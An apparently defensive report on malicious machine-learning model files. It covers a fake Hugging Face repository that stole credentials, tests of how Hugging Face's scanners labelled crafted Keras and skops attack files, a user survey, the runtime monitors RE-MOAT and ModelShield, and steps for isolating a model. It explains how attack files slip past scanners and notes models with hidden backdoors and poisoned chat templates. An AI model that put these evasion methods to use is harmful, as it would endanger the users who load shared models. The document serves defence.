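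Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found nothing in the two places where the code was designed to send stolen data, so there are no known victims. This is fairly good evidence that there were none, although someone could have run the code undetected on a machine that couldn't upload anything.

The code uploaded stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using an access token included in the model. Restricting a company's servers to contacting only Hugging Face would not have stopped this. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but blocking uploads.

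An earlier attack relied on users running a script themselves, not on a model loader. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model in May 2026. Its page copied the original almost exactly but told people to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems. The script printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

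The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore poor evidence for Pluto Security's claim that it proves how far even a clumsy attack can spread. The fake popularity may still have helped attract real users, since people browse the trending list for new models. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, all uploaded two weeks earlier.

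## 2025–2026: Tests of scanners, safety labels and isolation

When a loader fails to stop hostile code, a user's remaining defenses are scanners and isolation. Hugging Face shows its scan results as a safety label, so many people see a verdict on a model without checking it themselves.

### Eleven files uploaded to Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues tested these labels with the six flaws they had found in Keras and skops. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded one attack for each flaw. Each attack opened a command shell on the victim's machine. They didn't disguise the attacks, and the flaws had been public for several weeks.

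For comparison, they made Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or none, each in both the HDF5 and `.keras` formats. The malicious HDF5 model was also one of the six attacks, so there were 11 files, seven malicious and four harmless.

Hugging Face used four scanners at the time. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, found nothing in any of the 11 files. Picklescan, which looks for dangerous pickle files, classified them all as "not a pickle", although one was a pickle file. The table shows what the other two scanners reported.

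| File | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras`, with a Python function named as a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, turns safe mode off | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| `.keras`, malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HDF5, malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| skops, `MethodNode` attack | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
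| skops, `OperatorFuncNode` attack | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file named `.skops` | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HDF5, harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, no Lambda layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| HDF5, no Lambda layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

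The final label was right for four of the seven malicious files and two of the four harmless ones. The researchers chose files likely to expose weaknesses, so these figures don't measure how often labels are wrong across the site.

Hugging Face uses the most serious scanner verdict as the final label. This helped with the first attack, which only Protect AI's scanner caught, but it also lets one scanner's false alarm mark a harmless model as unsafe.

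The worst result was the "Safe" label on two malicious skops files. Neither company's scanner supported the format, but Protect AI's "No issue" result suggests that its scanner had checked the files and found them clean. "Not checked" would have been more accurate. The missing label on the second file is also easy to misread. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may still be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed.

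### Why scanners make both kinds of mistake

A scanner that flags every Lambda layer will raise false alarms, because many of these layers are harmless, and people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. JFrog (2025) complained that Hugging Face had marked more than 28,000 models as suspicious, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

The alternative is to extract the layer's bytecode, turn it back into readable code and judge what it does. Protect AI described how its commercial scanner used this method to find a Lambda layer that downloaded and ran a program. *ScanMe / Models*, a Palo Alto Networks scan result from November 2024, shows that Protect AI's rules already rated a Lambda layer that could run code "Suspicious" and one with malicious code "Unsafe". In the test, however, Protect AI's scanner got the two `.keras` files with Lambda layers the wrong way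 round. JFrog also said that it analysed the code, but its scanner reported malicious code in both harmless layers.

Extracting code doesn't help a scanner detect an attack that only names a function already on the victim's computer. The scanner has to know which names are dangerous, so it has the same weakness as Hydra's blocklist. Protect AI's scanner caught the first Keras attack after the company added detection for that flaw, as it announced in *4M Models Scanned*. Such detection can't protect anyone who loads a malicious model before the flaw is known.

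Scanners can also misidentify file types. Digregorio and colleagues re-uploaded their malicious pickle file with different extensions. Picklescan recognised it with the extensions `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` and `.onnx`, but not with `.skops`, `.keras` or `.json`. The vulnerable version of skops ignored file names, so it would have opened a file that Picklescan had skipped.

A scanner can look accurate if a test counts only the files on which it reaches a verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files. ModelScan made no mistakes when it gave a verdict, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious files. ModelAudit caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless files. These rates may not apply to other formats, but a company that accepts files whose scans didn't finish would risk letting in malicious ones in any format.

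There is little evidence on whether the scanners have since improved. JFrog now documents a check for the attack its scanner missed, in which a Keras file names a function as a layer, but the check still looks for well-known dangerous names. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *onda01 / poc-keras-safe-mode-bypass* rated a demonstration of a safe-mode bypass only "Suspicious", partly under the general rule for Lambda layers. Hugging Face also added results from VirusTotal, which VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025. These may help with known malware, but ClamAV's results suggest that general antivirus software is poor at recognising attacks specific to model formats.

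### How people judge the safety options

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people they recruited through social media and direct contact, without telling them the survey was about security. Sixty-two people finished it, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine of those 53 specialised in cybersecurity.

Respondents saw four short scripts for loading a shared model, two in Keras and two in PyTorch. The scripts in each pair differed mainly in whether the protective option was on. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with each script, from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

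| | Option off | Option on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode`: average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Keras `safe_mode`: worried about code execution | 44 people | 8 people |
| PyTorch `weights_only`: average comfort | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| PyTorch `weights_only`: worried about code execution | 28 people | 13 people |

Half of the eight people who still worried about code execution with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists.

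Keras and PyTorch can both run an attacker's code with these options off, but far more respondents worried about this with Keras, perhaps because `safe_mode=False` looks more alarming than `weights_only=False`. Respondents' comfort may have risen less for PyTorch because they learned that, with `weights_only` on, they would have to get the model's code separately. The survey can't separate these explanations.

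Statistical tests suggest that neither rise in comfort was due to chance, but the 53 volunteers may not represent everyone who uses models. Seeing nearly identical scripts may also have encouraged people to rate the one with the protective option higher. The survey recorded how people felt about the scripts, not what they do at work. Even so, 39 of the 53 said a site with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable, which makes a mistaken "Safe" label more dangerous.

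### Watching what a model does

RE-MOAT, the monitoring tool that Digregorio and colleagues built in 2026, runs a model and watches what it does to the computer. It relies on models being much more alike than ordinary programs are. Two PyTorch models need almost the same access to a computer, while the access needed by a text editor and a web browser differs greatly.

RE-MOAT records *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, contact a server or start another program. It works as follows:

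1. It starts the machine-learning library and finishes any setup, such as checking for a graphics processor, so that these actions don't appear in the recording.
2. It starts recording just before the library loads the model or makes a prediction, and stops immediately afterwards.
3. It translates each system call into an action, such as reading a particular file.
4. It compares the action with an allowlist for that library and stage, and reports anything that isn't on the list.

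RE-MOAT has five allowlists, with 4 to 21 entries each, for loading and prediction in PyTorch and Keras and for prediction in TensorFlow. The design also allows for monitoring further training, but there is no list for that yet. The table shows most of what four of the lists permit.

| Stage | Files the model may read | Other permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in PyTorch | Python's files and the model's folder | Writing PyTorch's temporary files |
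| Loading in Keras | The same, plus a few system files, including one on memory | Running `uname`, which identifies the operating system |
| Prediction in Keras | Python's files, the model's folder and a few system files | Running `uname`, changing memory permissions |
| Prediction in TensorFlow | The same, plus files describing the processor | Running `uname`, changing memory permissions |

The researchers drew up the lists from 600 models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They then tested RE-MOAT on 31 attacks, including the four TensorFlow attacks by Zhu and colleagues and others based on known flaws in Keras and PyTorch. RE-MOAT detected all 31 without rules written for those flaws.

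The researchers also had RE-MOAT load 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were malicious. This is strong evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, because nobody inspected the rest by hand. The researchers also left out almost 11,000 files that needed extra libraries, and they only loaded the models in this test, without running predictions.

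In a third test, on 334 pickle-based models, RE-MOAT's result depended on which files counted as malicious. It missed 21 of the 80 files that earlier research had labelled malicious. Most of the 21 only printed a message, so the researchers relabelled them all as harmless, and under the new labels RE-MOAT missed none. Relabelling them makes sense for a tool meant to detect damage, but a company would still want to know that a file contained hidden code. PickleBall, a loader that allows only the functions a particular library needs, caught all 80 but rejected about a fifth of the harmless models. It also works only with pickle.

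On a laptop, RE-MOAT's setup took up to about 2.3 seconds on average and its monitoring added as much as 3.2 seconds, which is fast enough for checking uploads.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, instead looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a login key and then sending a similar amount of data to another computer. It loads the model, then runs a prediction on a suitable made-up input, such as a random image. Running a prediction matters because 19 of the 41 malicious models it found on Hugging Face acted only after loading. Half of its scans finished within about 12 seconds.

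ModelShield works best alongside ordinary scanners. On a sample of 10,000 models, four such scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

Neither tool can detect an attack that never starts during the test. A random image or sentence won't trigger code that waits for a certain phrase or date, and ModelShield's Linux machines can't run attacks written for Windows. An attacker could also write code that stays inactive when it detects monitoring, although Digregorio and colleagues knew of no real model that did this.

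### How to isolate a model

Isolation protects against such delayed attacks because it stays in place while the model is in use. TensorFlow's developers have long recommended it. RE-MOAT's lists suggest that isolation wouldn't disrupt most models, since none of the lists in the table includes network access and only PyTorch's allows writing files.

A careful setup for a stranger's model looks like this:

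1. Download the files without loading them, and put them in a new folder of their own.
2. Start a container or virtual machine that has no login keys, cloud credentials, access tokens or personal files.
3. Block all network access, including access to the company's internal systems.
4. Make the model and the installed software read-only, and provide an empty temporary folder for anything the loader has to write.
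5. Limit memory and running time, in case the model contains an endless loop.
6. Load and use the model there, then delete the whole environment.

In Docker, a common program for running containers, the options `--network none` and `--read-only` cover much of steps 3 and 4. A virtual machine is safer than a container because containers share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core could let an attacker escape the container. The last step matters because malicious code saved in a cache can run again later without a network connection, as Siddiq and colleagues point out.

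Blocking the network would have stopped two attacks that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in 2026. One model was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, but its weights file was 10 kilobytes instead of the expected size of about 300 megabytes. It opened a connection that let the attacker control the victim's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. The other model collected system details and settings, which can include passwords, and sent them to outside servers. Both used pickle, but blocking the network works the same way for any format.

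Someone who needs only a model's weights can use isolation once, to convert the file. An isolated process loads the suspicious file and copies its arrays into a safetensors file. A second process, outside the isolation, builds the model from trusted library code and loads the arrays into it. Hostile code may have tampered with the safetensors file, so the second process should check that the arrays have the expected names and sizes, and ignore any text in the header. The configuration, tokenizer and chat template should come from the model's original developer.

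This conversion doesn't work if the architecture exists only in the stranger's own Python files.

### What isolation stops on each path

The table assumes that the isolation lasts as long as the model is in use.

| Path | What isolation stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow graphs | Stealing private files, overwriting programs, contacting a server | Misuse of the inputs that users send |
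| Model packages | The same, for the package's Python or machine code | Installation, which often needs a network and so needs its own isolated step |
| Code from model repositories | The same, for downloaded Python files | Custom code that alters the answers |
| ONNX models | Loading private files as weights, and most damage by a custom operator's library | Hidden behaviour in the graph that changes the output |
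| Keras models | Most damage by Lambda layers and named functions | Lambda layers that alter the answers |
| Chat templates | Most damage by commands in a template that escapes the sandbox | Poisoned templates, which only add or remove text |

A company that tests a model in isolation and then moves it to an ordinary server is still exposed to attacks that run only during inference. A public service can keep the model isolated by having a separate program receive requests from the network, pass only the inputs to the model and return its answers.

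The isolated model still receives everything users send it. A malicious model could store one customer's message and return it when the attacker sends a particular request. Giving each customer a separate copy of the model, with its own temporary folder, prevents this.

Isolating a model also can't make its answers trustworthy. JFrog lists ONNX models with hidden *backdoors*, which produce unexpected outputs without access to files or the network. A model with a poisoned chat template can suggest a harmful command. If an agent or user runs that command outside the container, it can cause damage there, so the agent needs its own isolation.
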